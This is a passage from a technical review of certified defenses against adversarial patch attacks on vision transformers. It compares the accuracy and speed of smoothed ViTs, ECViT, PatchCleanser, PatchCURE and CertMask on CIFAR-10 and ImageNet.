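Smoothing reduces accuracy less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With 4-pixel strips, ViT-B drops from 97.1% to 90.8%, and it certifies 78.1% of the images against 2 by 2 patches and 67.6% against 4 by 4 patches. On a sample of 5,000 images, ECViT-B reaches 93.5% standard accuracy and certifies 82.8% and 76.4% against the same patch sizes. The advantage over earlier defenses is also smaller on CIFAR-10. Against 4 by 4 patches, the smoothed ViT-B certifies only 2.7 points more than BagCert, the single-pass convolutional defense, which Chen and colleagues list at 64.9%. On ImageNet, its lead over BagCert is about 15 points against patches covering 2% of the image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and tiny images, so it is a poor guide to how much a defense would reduce accuracy in practice.

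### What the certified figures mean for an image

Certified accuracy looks low next to standard accuracy, and the plain reading is the right one. Against patches that cover 2% of an ImageNet photograph, 100 test images divide as follows when every strip votes:

| Model | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without a guarantee | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 19 | 38 | 31 | 31 |
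| Smoothed ViT-B, width 37 | 38 | 35 | 27 |
| ECViT-B, width 37 | 42 | 37 | 21 |

About six images in ten have no certified correct answer, even though a 32 by 32 patch covers very little of the image. Some are misclassified before any attack, and for the others the vote is too close to certify. All three smoothed models certify only slightly more than half of the images they classify correctly.

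The certified share falls as the patch grows. For the smoothed ViT-B with 19-pixel strips, it drops from 44% with a 1% patch to 34% with a 3% patch. Chen and colleagues report that ECViT-B still certifies about 17% of ImageNet images when the patch covers 10% of the image. Such a patch is 71 pixels wide, so with 37-pixel strips the winning label must lead by more than 214 of the 224 votes. Some images still pass this test, which suggests that they are recognizable from almost every strip.

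### Undefended models under attack

Xiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 0 for undefended models in their comparison of defenses. This means only that nobody has proved these models robust to patch attacks. Experiments are needed to measure how often an attack succeeds.

Those experiments give low accuracy when the attacker chooses the patch well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attacked an undefended ViT-B/16 with patches of 40 by 40 pixels and measured an accuracy of 3.6%. The smoothed ViT-B certifies about 34% of images against patches of 39 by 39 pixels. The two figures come from different experiments but are easy to compare, because 3.6% is an upper bound on the undefended model's accuracy under the worst possible attack, and 34% is a lower bound on the smoothed model's. The extra pixel of patch width would lower the smoothed model's figure very little.

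The higher accuracy of transformers on ordinary photographs does not protect them from adversarial patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin, in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that vision transformers cope better than convolutional networks when natural corruption, such as noise or blur, affects individual tiles, but are more vulnerable when an attacker chooses the changes.

With 37-pixel strips and every strip voting, the smoothed ViT-B's accuracy is 8.5 percentage points lower than the undefended ViT-B's on unattacked images, but at least 30 points higher on images attacked with a 3% patch. Smoothing therefore guarantees higher average accuracy once attackers have tampered with more than roughly 22% of the images. If no attack ever succeeded against the smoothed model, the threshold would be about 11%.

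Few systems face attacks on close to a tenth of their images, so an undefended model usually has higher average accuracy. Whether a certified defense is worthwhile depends on how much worse a deliberate error is than an accidental one. A shop that sorts product photographs has little reason to accept 8 or 9 extra errors per hundred images. A system that controls access to a building might have reason to accept them, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when to try.

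### Measured accuracy and certified accuracy

An undefended model can appear more robust than a defended one when its measured accuracy under attack is compared with the defended model's certified accuracy. For example, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests the masking defense PatchCleanser on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Without a defense, the networks kept an accuracy of 70.0% to 80.7% under a real attack. With PatchCleanser and special training, two of the networks had certified accuracies of 53.5% and 60.0%, which makes them appear less robust than the undefended networks.

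Under the same kind of attack, however, the two defended networks classified 80.9% and 85.7% of the images correctly. Their accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore between 53.5% and 80.9% for one network and between 60.0% and 85.7% for the other. These upper bounds are probably too high, because the experimenters optimized the patches against the undefended versions. The undefended networks have only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might reduce their accuracy to almost nothing.

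The same caution applies to empirical defenses. Filtered-ViT kept 46.3% accuracy under four patches that each cover 1% of the image, which is higher than the 43.8% that the smoothed ViT-B certifies against a single patch of that size. But the 46.3% was measured only on the patches that Khanal and colleagues tried, and it does not guarantee accuracy against an attacker who designs patches to get through the filter.

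### Where smoothed transformers stand now

Later defenses have overtaken the smoothed ViTs of 2021 in both accuracy and speed. The most useful comparison is in *PatchCURE*, where Xiang and colleagues timed many defenses on one RTX A4000 GPU, in batches of four images and with loading time included. They took ECViT's accuracies from the original paper, because its code was not public. All the certified figures below are for a single 32 by 32 patch on ImageNet:

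| Model | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | none | 191.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, most robust version | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, fastest version | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| ECViT-B | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCURE, fast version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCleanser, fast version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

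The fast version of PatchCURE, which confines attention to pairs of tile columns, is much closer to "comparable" to an undefended model. It is 5.4 points less accurate than the undefended ViT-B and processes almost as many images per second. Processing a single image takes 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 for the undefended model. The 0.8 images per second for the smoothed ViT-B is probably too low, because Xiang and colleagues seem to have run it without token dropping. Even if it took only 62 times as long as the undefended model, as on the A100, it would process about 3 images per second. Part of PatchCURE's lead in accuracy comes from a better starting checkpoint. Strip voting with the same kind of checkpoint reaches 75.8% standard and 40.4% certified accuracy, both still lower than PatchCURE's.

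PatchCleanser certifies far more images and lowers standard accuracy by only about one point. It dates from 2021, like the smoothed ViTs, but Salman and colleagues do not include it in their comparison, so their claim to the best certified accuracy holds only among the defenses they list. Later training methods have improved PatchCleanser. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite 82.4% standard and 64.9% certified accuracy against 2% patches for one of these methods. They report 84.5% and 75.5% for their own defense, which replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. The undefended network has a standard accuracy of 84.8%.

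The 75.5% should be treated with caution, because the four theorems in *CertMask* prove only that enough masks cover every possible patch. In the tested setting, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, six of which hide the patch completely. If the labels disagree, the classifier returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The theorems do not rule out a patch that leaves the correct label on one of the other 1,170 copies and changes the rest to "toaster". The correct label would then appear seven times, and the classifier would return "toaster". The 75.5% is also close to the 74.6% that Li and colleagues certified for detection with hidden squares of the same size, so it may reflect that weaker guarantee, under which the defense only has to detect an attack.

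Strip voting is still used as a baseline. In *MRCert* (October 2026), Zhou and colleagues choose PatchCURE as the leading masking defense and a strip vote from *CrossCert* as the leading smoothing defense. They cite Salman and colleagues among the teams whose defenses made the vision transformer the usual base model, and every defense they compare uses one.
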